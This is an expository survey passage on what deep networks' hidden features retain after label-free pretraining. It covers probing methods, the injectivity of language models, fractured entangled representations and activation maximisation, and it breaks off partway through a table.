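# What deep networks capture and lose when pretrained without labels: evidence from their hidden features

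## Hidden features, pretraining without labels, and fine-tuning

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training gradually changes the weights so that the output moves closer to a target. For most of the 2010s, the usual target for an image network was a label that a person had attached to the picture, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Engineers now first train most large networks on raw data, with a target that comes from the data itself, such as a missing word or a hidden patch of an image. This stage is pretraining without labels, also called unsupervised or self-supervised learning. A second and usually much shorter stage, fine-tuning, adapts the network to a particular job.

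Fine-tuning starts from whatever the hidden layers (those between input and output) already encode, so researchers have examined pretrained networks to find out what that is.

### Layers, representations and features

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the representation responds to.

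Synthetic pictures are a convenient test case because their makers know exactly what varies in them. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) used pictures of single flat shapes in which a program sets six factors: shape (3 values), colour (10), size (6), orientation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). Suppose a network trained on these pictures has a unit whose activation is high for red shapes and low for all others. Redness is then a feature of that unit's layer, represented by a single unit.

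A network need not represent a property in a single unit. For example, one unit's activation might equal redness plus height in the picture, and another's might equal redness minus height. Neither unit tracks redness alone, but adding the two activations gives twice the redness, and subtracting the second from the first gives twice the height. Redness then corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of units. Orientation needs more than one direction. An angle of 359 degrees is almost the same as an angle of 0, so a single number running from low to high would put nearly identical pictures at opposite ends of the scale. A network can instead lay the angles out around a circle, which takes two directions. Several directions together form a subspace.

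Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that whether single units deserve special attention depends on the layer. In some layers, a non-linear function acts on each unit separately (a common one sets every negative number to zero), and this makes the individual units meaningful. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, also has a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual units, so features there may lie along any direction. Many researchers also suspect that layers hold more features than they have units, by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This idea, the superposition hypothesis, would explain why one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still consider it a hypothesis, partly because units can mix concepts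 even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own. They also treat the idea that features are straight-line directions as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples.

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: a neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, or a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes a more basic distinction between the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network, and the content, which is what that thing represents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the content sense, defining a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes with a direction and a strength. This sense works better for questions about what training keeps, because redness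 can move from one direction to another during training without being lost. Identifying the feature with its direction would mean wrongly counting that move as a loss.

### Three families of label-free objective

The oldest family of methods trains a network to rebuild its input. An autoencoder has an encoder *f* that maps the input *x* to a representation and a decoder *g* that maps the representation back. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes the standard form, in which training minimises the squared error ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖², summed over the data. The representation is often much smaller than the input, so the network cannot simply copy it. Restricted Boltzmann machines, prominent in the 2000s, take a probabilistic approach to a similar goal. They connect a layer of hidden units to a layer that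 represents the data, and training adjusts the connections until the patterns the machine generates resemble the data. Masked autoencoders, a more recent design, are trained to fill in hidden patches of an image.

All of these reward whatever reduces the error, pixel by pixel. Valpola (2014), in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning*, pointed out that an abstract feature such as "a face" cannot reduce this error by itself, because the decoder also needs the face's position, size and orientation to reconstruct any pixel correctly. An ordinary autoencoder therefore has trouble discarding any detail. When it lacks room for every detail, it keeps the ones that cover the most pixels. With the coloured shapes, a wrong colour or a badly wrong position adds error at every pixel the shape covers, while drawing an ellipse in place of a square of the same size adds error only where the outlines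 differ.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) shows that the directions in pixel space that explain most of the variation between photographs can be less useful for classifying them than directions that explain little. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, a classifier given only the top directions, which explain 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy. A classifier given only the bottom directions, which explain 20%, reached 55%. This mismatch nearly vanished for images without a background and grew with higher resolution and finer classes.

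The second family trains a network to give matching representations to two altered copies, or views, of the same input. For images, the alterations are typically random crops and colour changes. A network could satisfy this objective perfectly by producing the same output for every input, a failure known as collapse, and methods differ mainly in how they prevent it. Contrastive methods, of which SimCLR is the best known, push the representations of different images apart. Self-distillation trains one copy of the network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. In DINO, a self-distillation method that *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes in detail, the teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. DINO avoids collapse by subtracting a running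 average from the teacher's outputs and then sharpening them. Most view-matching networks consist of a backbone and a small projector on top. The loss is computed on the projector's output, but engineers usually discard the projector after pretraining and keep only the backbone.

This objective rewards features that the views share and features that distinguish one image from another. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) give the example of faces with altered colours, where the network might keep whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour. They proved, for an idealised version of the objective, that a representation with room for *r* numbers retains the *r* patterns that are most stable from view to view. A later task survives fully, partly or not at all, depending on how much of it those patterns cover. For the coloured shapes,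 random crops move the shape and recolouring changes its hue, so shape is the most likely of the three factors to be kept, whereas it is the least likely under a pixel-rebuilding objective.

Neither view-matching nor rebuilding is better for all data. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved linear versions of both exactly, using data that mixed useful signal with irrelevant noise. A linear model trained with labels learned to ignore the noise if it had enough examples, whatever alterations the researchers applied to the data. Without labels, both methods also needed the alterations to resemble the noise closely enough, however many examples they had. View-matching required less resemblance than rebuilding when the noise was strong, and more when it was weak. These results are for linear models, but the researchers also found that view-matching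 methods for deep networks were more robust than masked autoencoders to severely corrupted images.

Next-token prediction, the third family, is the standard objective for language models. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The network can reduce this loss by keeping any information from the earlier text that helps predict the next token, such as spelling, grammar, topic and who is speaking. Keeping a property that rarely affects the next token barely reduces the loss, even if readers care about that property. The same procedure can be applied to images if a program cuts them into small squares and lines the squares up in reading order. With the coloured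 shapes, colour would help prediction once the first coloured square had appeared, and the outline would help predict where each row of colour stops. Unlike the choice of views, this objective does not specify any factor as irrelevant.

### How little a label specifies

A label that picks one class out of 1,000 carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, which is just under 10. Valpola estimated that each of the 256-by-256 colour images that go with such labels contains several orders of magnitude more information. Uncompressed, such an image takes up about 1.6 million bits. The six factors of the coloured shapes have 7,372,800 combinations, so a full description of one picture takes about 22.8 bits if all combinations are equally common. Naming the shape takes 1.6 of those bits, the colour 3.3 and the position 10. A network trained to name the shape gets no reward for encoding the other 21 bits.

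Counting raw bits overstates the advantage of the input, though. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, distinguish between structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and content that it can never predict. An animal photograph with its pixels shuffled still contains plenty of information in the classical sense, but training on such images teaches a network almost nothing. They use the same distinction to explain why pretraining on text transfers to more tasks than pretraining on images. The bit count also limits only what the target specifies. A network trained on labels can still carry information about colour and position that the labels don't require, because nothing removed it. The count therefore gives a reason to expect training with and without labels to keep different information, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

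### Fine-tuning, frozen backbones and linear probes

To fine-tune a pretrained network, engineers usually attach a new output layer, or reuse the old one, and continue training on examples of the task. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so the hidden features can change too. Engineers can instead freeze the pretrained layers and train only a small model on their representations. This small model is called a probe when it is used for measurement. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer.

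A linear probe on a frozen backbone measures how well a linear model can perform a task using the pretrained features as they are. Full fine-tuning also updates the backbone, so its score measures how well the network can perform after further training from the pretrained weights.

### Four fates of a factor

Eastwood and colleagues trained SimCLR on the coloured shapes with weak, medium and strong alterations, then used a linear model to try to predict each factor from the trained network's output. The scores below are *r*², the share of a factor's variation that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the last row, they also raised the weight on agreement between views until the representations of the two views almost coincided.

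| Alterations | Shape | Colour | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Strong | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Strong, with agreement enforced | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A linear model recovers shape perfectly in every row, so shape is always *readable*. Colour and position are readable under weak alterations and mostly gone under strong ones. With agreement enforced, position looks *discarded*, meaning that pictures which differ only in position get the same representation, so no model of any kind could tell them apart from it.

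A low linear score is not enough to show that the network discarded a factor, because the factor may be present but hard for a linear probe to read. If all blue shapes land near the centre of a plane and all red ones on a ring around it, no straight line separates the two groups. A linear probe then does badly, but a probe that measures distance from the centre makes no mistakes. Orientation in the same experiment is ambiguous in this way. It scored only 0.30 even under weak alterations, and the score is not enough to determine whether the network dropped the angle or encoded it as a circle. (Some of the angle was never in the picture, since a square turned through 90 degrees looks the same.) Masked autoencoders may be a larger example. Balestriero and LeCun report that fine-tuning raises these models' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, from about 70% to 84%.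 Fine-tuning could produce this jump by making existing information easier to read or by adding new features, and the two scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Scores also depend on which layer is measured, because a factor can be missing from one layer and readable a few layers earlier. The scores in the table come from after the projector, the part of the network that engineers normally throw away. When Eastwood and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet and ran linear probes for 13 other tasks, the average score was 47.9 after the projector and 68.9 before it.

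Finally, training can *distort* information by adding something to it. Suppose a network stores a vector for each small square of the picture, and training has added to every vector a large component that depends only on the square's position in the grid. Two patches of the same red in opposite corners would then have quite different vectors. Distortion differs from loss because the colour information is still there, and subtracting the added component would recover it. The coloured-shapes experiment does not test for distortion.

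For each factor of the input, we should therefore ask whether pretraining left it readable at each layer of the network, left it present but hard to read, discarded it or distorted it, and whether fine-tuning then changes its state.

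## Three senses of "captured": present, readable and used

The claim that a network has captured a property can mean three things. Let *H* be the representation that a layer produces for a randomly chosen input, and let *Y* be the property, such as the colour of a shape. *Y* is present in *H* if the mutual information *I*(*H*;*Y*) is above zero, meaning that *H* and *Y* are not statistically independent. *Y* is readable from *H* if a restricted probe, usually a linear one, can predict *Y* from *H*. *Y* is used if removing the information about *Y* from *H* changes the network's output. Most studies of hidden features measure readability, and people make mistakes when they treat a readability score as evidence about presence or use.

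### One bit that no straight line can find

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing *H* reduces uncertainty about *Y*:

*I*(*H*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*h*,*y*) log₂ [ *p*(*h*,*y*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*y*)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values that *H* and *Y* can take. For ten equally common colours, it ranges from 0 to 3.3 bits, and at 3.3 bits the representation settles the colour completely.

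No layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. By the data-processing inequality, if *H*₂ depends on the input only through *H*₁, then *I*(*H*₂;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*H*₁;*Y*). The raw pixels are therefore at least as informative as any layer, so mutual information alone can't explain why anyone would prefer a network's features to the pixels.

Readability can rise from layer to layer even though information cannot. Suppose *H* consists of two independent units, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let *Y* be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (the exclusive-or function, XOR). The two units determine *Y*, so *I*(*H*;*Y*) is one bit. But if we plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, the two corners where *Y* is 0 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The best line gets three of the four corners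 right. A linear probe trained in the usual way, to minimise the log loss, does even worse, because the optimal probe ignores both units and gives each answer a probability of 50%.

Now let the next layer add a third unit equal to the product *ab*. Since *Y* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, a linear probe can compute *Y* exactly as a weighted sum of the three units. The new layer makes *Y* readable by a linear probe without adding any information about it.

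*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines usable information, which expresses this difference in bits. It is the lowest average log loss that probes in a family *V* can reach without seeing *H*, minus the lowest they can reach with it. In the example with two units, usable information is 0 bits if *V* contains only linear probes and 1 bit if it contains every function, in which case it equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which removes none of a text's information in the classical sense but makes it unusable to a reader without the key.

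### Language models keep every prompt distinct

For language models, almost everything about the prompt is present. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, in which each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. They proved that, with probability one, such a model is injective, meaning that it never gives two different prompts exactly the same representation at the last token. The proof assumes random initial weights and smooth activation functions, and it holds after any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

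The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so either the distance is zero for every setting of the weights, or the settings where it is zero take up no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, for instance by making one attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in a set without volume. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because its steps cannot map a region with volume onto a set without it.

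They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, making about five billion pairwise comparisons, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then used an algorithm to recover prompts from hidden representations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, without an error. However, the algorithm needs the vectors at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

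*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes invertibility over all possible vectors from invertibility over the limited set that real prompts produce. Transformers are not invertible in the first sense, because they contain operations, such as normalisation, that map many vectors to one, but they are invertible in the second.

In the models that Nikolaou and colleagues cover, the last token's exact representation contains every property that the prompt determines, such as its topic or its seventh letter. They correctly conclude that when a probe fails on these exact vectors, missing information is not the reason. But a network with random weights also preserves these properties, so presence doesn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one and is a poor definition of what training captures. It is more useful to define loss relative to a reader. A property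 can be lost to linear probes, for example, to a network fine-tuned on a thousand examples, or to any reader with limited numerical precision.

In practice, whether different prompts keep distinct representations depends on numerical precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number with activations rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights still lets the activations differ by small amounts.) Two prompts can have distinct representations that are too close together for a coarse measurement to separate. This helps to reconcile injectivity with work such as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which describes language-model training as lossy compression. Across 47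 models, the paper found that those devoting a smaller share of their information to the current token, and a larger share to the nearby context, tended to perform better.

The theorem does not cover vision networks. Nikolaou and colleagues list vision transformers as an open problem, and their proof excludes activation functions with a sharp corner, which many vision networks use. For a vision network, a failed probe may therefore mean the information is gone.

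### What a probe score leaves open

If a representation loses nothing, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) drew attention to this problem and proposed a way to measure it. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task in which every distinct word got a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

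A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence that the representation organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), while selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise the random labels.

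Control tasks, which correct for crediting the representation with what the probe has memorised, have drawn two main criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike any real language task, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control, so the best model for the control is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Its prompt-based method reached 74.5% on them, which under that assumption would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

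How a control is designed matters more than whether it follows the specific 2019 procedure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

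Accuracy also doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the representations *h*, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label *y* a probability *p*(*y*|*h*), Alice can send that label in −log₂ *p*(*y*|*h*) bits, so a good probe makes the message short. Alice also needs bits to convey the probe itself, since Bob doesn't start with it.

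Voita and Titov accounted for the probe's complexity in two ways. One method adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The other, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and then sender and receiver both train a probe on them. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, and both retrain on all the labels sent so far. If the probe learns from few examples, the blocks soon take few bits to send. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the online code took 96 kilobits for the real parts of speech and 515 for the random labels, although accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5% and 91.9%.

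Their results for ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its neighbours, show that the two corrections can disagree. Accuracy was higher on random labels than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative, but the online code was much shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits against 302). A probe can learn the regularity in parts of speech from few examples, which the final accuracy does not show. Mutual information limits how much any such code can compress the labels, but a representation with high mutual information can still need a long code.

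Neither selectivity nor description length shows whether the network uses a property, since neither involves the network's own output. Elazar and colleagues tested use directly in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased a property such as part of speech from the hidden representations of the language model BERT, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that a high probe score for a property did not mean that the model used it to predict words.

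Erasing any information can do damage, so the test needs controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks: the representation contains the property, removing it makes predictions worse, removing an equal amount of random information does less harm, and putting the property back restores performance. The paper also replaces the original erasure procedure with more precise ones to preserve unrelated information.

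These erasure methods remove only what linear probes can read. In the XOR example, the average representation is the same for both values of *Y*, so a method that deletes the direction between the two averages would delete nothing. A later layer could still compute the product *ab* and use it. Amnesic probing can therefore provide good evidence that a network uses a linearly readable property, but a negative result cannot rule out that the network uses the property in a nonlinear form.

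More recent work on language models compares what a layer contains with what reaches the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) divides the information about the truth in the model's answer by the information about the truth in its hidden state. The data-processing inequality keeps this ratio between 0 and 1, and a ratio near 0 means that the hidden state encodes the right answer but the output barely reflects it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a linear probe on each layer with the model's own output matrix applied directly to that layer. A positive gap means that the probe recovers more than the output matrix does, though a later layer may still convert the rest into a form that the output matrix can read.

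### Depth in vision transformers

One way to investigate a low linear score is to try progressively stronger probes. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, did this for depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a scene. They froze three large vision transformers: DINOv2, a self-distillation model; MAE, a masked autoencoder; and iBOT, which combines the two approaches. They then gave patch features from several layers of each network to three probes. The linear probe predicts depth at each patch from that patch's features alone. The token-wise probe does the same with an added nonlinear hidden layer. The full decoder can combine features from across the whole image and at several scales. The scores below are the share of depth predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the truth,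 on photographs of indoor scenes.

| Backbone | Linear | Token-wise nonlinear | Full decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

For DINOv2, the linear probe scores within 0.033 of the full decoder, so nearly all the depth information that any of these probes can recover is linearly readable. For MAE, nonlinear processing within each patch adds 0.036 to the linear score, and sharing information between patches adds another 0.063. MAE therefore retains some depth information in nonlinear form, and some seems to be spread across patches. The linear scores somewhat overstate the difference between MAE and DINOv2, but a gap of 0.246 remains under the full decoder.

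That remaining gap does not show that depth is absent from MAE's features. Zhou and colleagues treat the full decoder's score as an upper bound on the geometry in the representation, but it is only a lower bound, because a larger decoder, a different design or more training data might recover more. The full decoder also has a more elaborate architecture than the token-wise probe, in addition to its view of other patches, so some of the 0.063 may not come from information spread over the image. A decoder this capable can also do some of the depth estimation itself, which is the problem that Hewitt and Liang raised about large probes. The experiment is strong evidence that depth is easier to read from DINOv2, but weak evidence about how much depth information each network contains.

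The same caution applies to changes from layer to layer. In DINOv2, linear probes for surface orientation did best at layer 18 of 24 and probes for depth at layer 21, while probes for object type were still improving at the last layer. The last layers cannot have added information about the objects, by the data-processing inequality, so they must have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read. Depth scores may have fallen after layer 21 because information about depth was lost, or only because it became harder for a linear probe to read.

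Readability even varies within a layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, reading the output of each operation inside each layer. Across 270 combinations of a vision model and an image dataset, the final layer's output, where most people attach a probe, was rarely the best place to read from. In 65% of the combinations, the best place was just after the nonlinear step inside a layer's feedforward block. On Quickdraw, a set of simple sketches, choosing the best location raised DINOv2's accuracy from 59.6% to 68.0%. The researchers picked that location by its test score, so someone choosing in advance would gain at most that much.

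### Coordinates that the readout ignores

Researchers might hope to avoid probes by inferring a network's representation from its behaviour. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows exactly when this fails. Write a network as *f* = *c* ∘ *h*, where *h* turns the input into a representation and the readout *c* turns the representation into an output. Now take any other quantity *q*(*x*) that depends on the input, append it to the representation, and have the readout ignore it:

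*h*′(*x*) = (*h*(*x*), *q*(*x*)),  *c*′(*u*, *v*) = *c*(*u*).

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. For example, let *h* encode only the shape in the coloured-shapes pictures, and let *q* be the colour. A linear probe for colour improves from chance to perfect accuracy and the representation is no longer invariant to recolouring, so colour is now present and readable. The network still does not use colour, and its shape predictions stay the same.

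The pairs (*h*, *c*) that produce the same outputs form a fiber. Sevetlidis proved that outputs determine a property of the representation exactly when the property is the same for every allowed pair in the fiber. Appending coordinates changes whether a representation is compressed, whether it is invariant and what a probe can read from it, so outputs alone establish none of these. He illustrated this with trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead a classifier. Networks trained under different constraints had similar accuracy but different representations.

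The theorem does not imply that ordinary training adds useless coordinates. Architecture, regularisation and the training procedure all favour some pairs over others, and the criterion only requires claims about a representation to rest on evidence of these effects or on direct measurement. This matters in practice for pretraining because engineers discard the original readout. A new readout can use information that the old one ignored, so two networks with identical pretraining outputs could differ in how well they suit a later task.

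### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Appended coordinates don't change the original computation. Two networks can also produce the same outputs through different computations, and the difference may appear only when someone intervenes inside them. Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that training for predictive accuracy does not determine which of these computations a network learns, and that it tends to produce representations that are hard to edit one part at a time. In the best-known demonstration, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

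Each network takes the position of one pixel as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Plotting a single hidden unit's activation at every position also gives a picture, which shows the unit's complete behaviour because the network has no other inputs.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors chose their favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. Nobody set the skull as a goal in advance. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in a standard layered form, gave the same architecture new random weights, and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did with a picture that looks the same.

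Their hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as the likeness of the two sides, through several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large models as well.

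Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, changing some single weights opened and closed the mouth or made one eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every sweep distorted the picture in ways that matched no recognisable feature. Since a clean feature could still lie along a direction that mixes many units, they also examined the main directions of variation across units and moved all the weights at once along random directions. The contrast persisted, including when the trained networks used ReLU, the standard activation function.

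The two networks differ in how their weights divide up the computation. Neither mutual information nor a comparison of outputs would reveal this difference, because both networks receive the same coordinates and produce practically the same colours. The difference matters when the weights change, as in fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues argue that learning is easier when small changes to the weights respect the regularities of the data.

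The main objection is that these are tiny networks, each trained on a single image. A network that only draws one skull gains nothing from treating symmetry as a general rule, whereas a network trained on millions of faces might. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that training on many skulls could either unify the representation or produce more fracture with a lower loss. Their evidence about large models is indirect. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. By their own argument, the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4 has a unified representation of addition. Nor does GPT-3's mistake show a fractured one, since a model can fail at a task for many reasons.

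Later experiments suggest that fracture depends on more than gradient descent. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, also trained small networks to draw Picbreeder images. They changed each weight slightly, had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object, and scored each network by the share of weights that passed. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero. Repeatedly removing units that duplicated others in the same layer, then retraining the rest, raised the scores above zero, with a peak at a particular number of layers for each picture. Gradient descent thus found partly organised solutions, but only with certain depths and wirings. Conversely, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models. One of the resulting skull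 networks was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its weights did not control separate features such as the eyes or mouth.

Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* offers an explanation that fits these mixed results. Networks can fit the same data in many ways. Training usually finds a patchwork solution first, and there is little pressure to unify it once the predictions are good. Unification can still happen when training strongly favours simple solutions and the data contain a regularity to discover.

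Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added such pressure deliberately. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the main network's hidden activations, and penalised the main network when its activations were hard to rebuild. With this penalty, gradient-trained networks that drew a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units. The researchers also tested the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a task on which networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty and weight decay (a standard pull towards small weights), the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. This extends the evidence beyond drawings of single images and suggests that more regular representations can help a network generalise.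 But the task follows one exact rule, so the result doesn't show how much fracture there is in large models trained on ordinary text and photographs.

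## What label-free training keeps that training on labels drops

In the skull networks, one picture could show everything a hidden unit did. A unit in an ordinary image network receives hundreds of pixels or more, and no single picture can show how it responds to all of them. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) instead looked for the picture that activates a unit most strongly, a technique they called activation maximisation.

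### Strokes, digit parts and digits

Activation maximisation keeps the trained weights *θ* fixed and adjusts the image *x*. For unit *i* in layer *j*, it searches for

*x*ₘₐₓ = arg max *h*ᵢⱼ(*θ*, *x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*,

where *h*ᵢⱼ is the unit's activation and *ρ* is the average magnitude of the images in the dataset. The search starts from random pixels. At each step, a program computes the gradient (how much a small change in each pixel would raise the activation), moves the pixels a little in that direction, and rescales the image to magnitude *ρ*. It stops when the activation no longer rises by much. Without the rescaling, the search could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its optimal image is simply a picture of its own weights.

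Erhan and colleagues applied this to two kinds of three-layer network trained without labels, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines and a stack of autoencoders that had learned to repair corrupted inputs. On handwritten digits, some third-layer units produced images that looked like rough digits. In a 2010 follow-up, the same group described strokes in the first layer of the Boltzmann machines, parts of digits in the second and whole digits in the third. When the researchers trained a similar network on labels alone, its first layer still had localised features, but they found the upper two layers harder to interpret. They made these comparisons by eye.

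The search could have ended at a different image each time, since a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starts per unit, and most led to roughly the same image. They also fed each unit's optimal image to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. But on patches of natural images, different starts no longer agreed once the patches grew from 12 to 20 pixels across. Even a reliable optimal image shows only the peak of a unit's response, not how far an input can differ from that image before the unit stops responding.

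### Units that tolerate movement

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured this directly. They set a threshold for each unit so that it fired on about 1% of random inputs, found inputs that excited it strongly, and altered those inputs slightly. A unit's invariance score is

*S* = *L*/*G*,

where *L* is the share of altered inputs on which the unit still fires and *G* is the share of random inputs on which it fires. Dividing by *G* prevents a unit from scoring well by firing all the time. With *G* at 1%, the maximum is 100.

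Some test inputs were synthetic stripes that the researchers shifted or rotated. Others were patches from videos shot at 60 frames a second, with the same patch up to five frames earlier or later as the altered input. In stacked autoencoders trained on outdoor photographs, scores rose modestly with depth. Deeper networks were slightly less tolerant of shifts but more tolerant of rotation. Regularisation had a larger effect than depth. Encouraging units to be mostly inactive and keeping the weights small raised the score of a one-layer network from 25.9 to 32.4.

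A convolutional network trained without labels improved much more between its first and second layers.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
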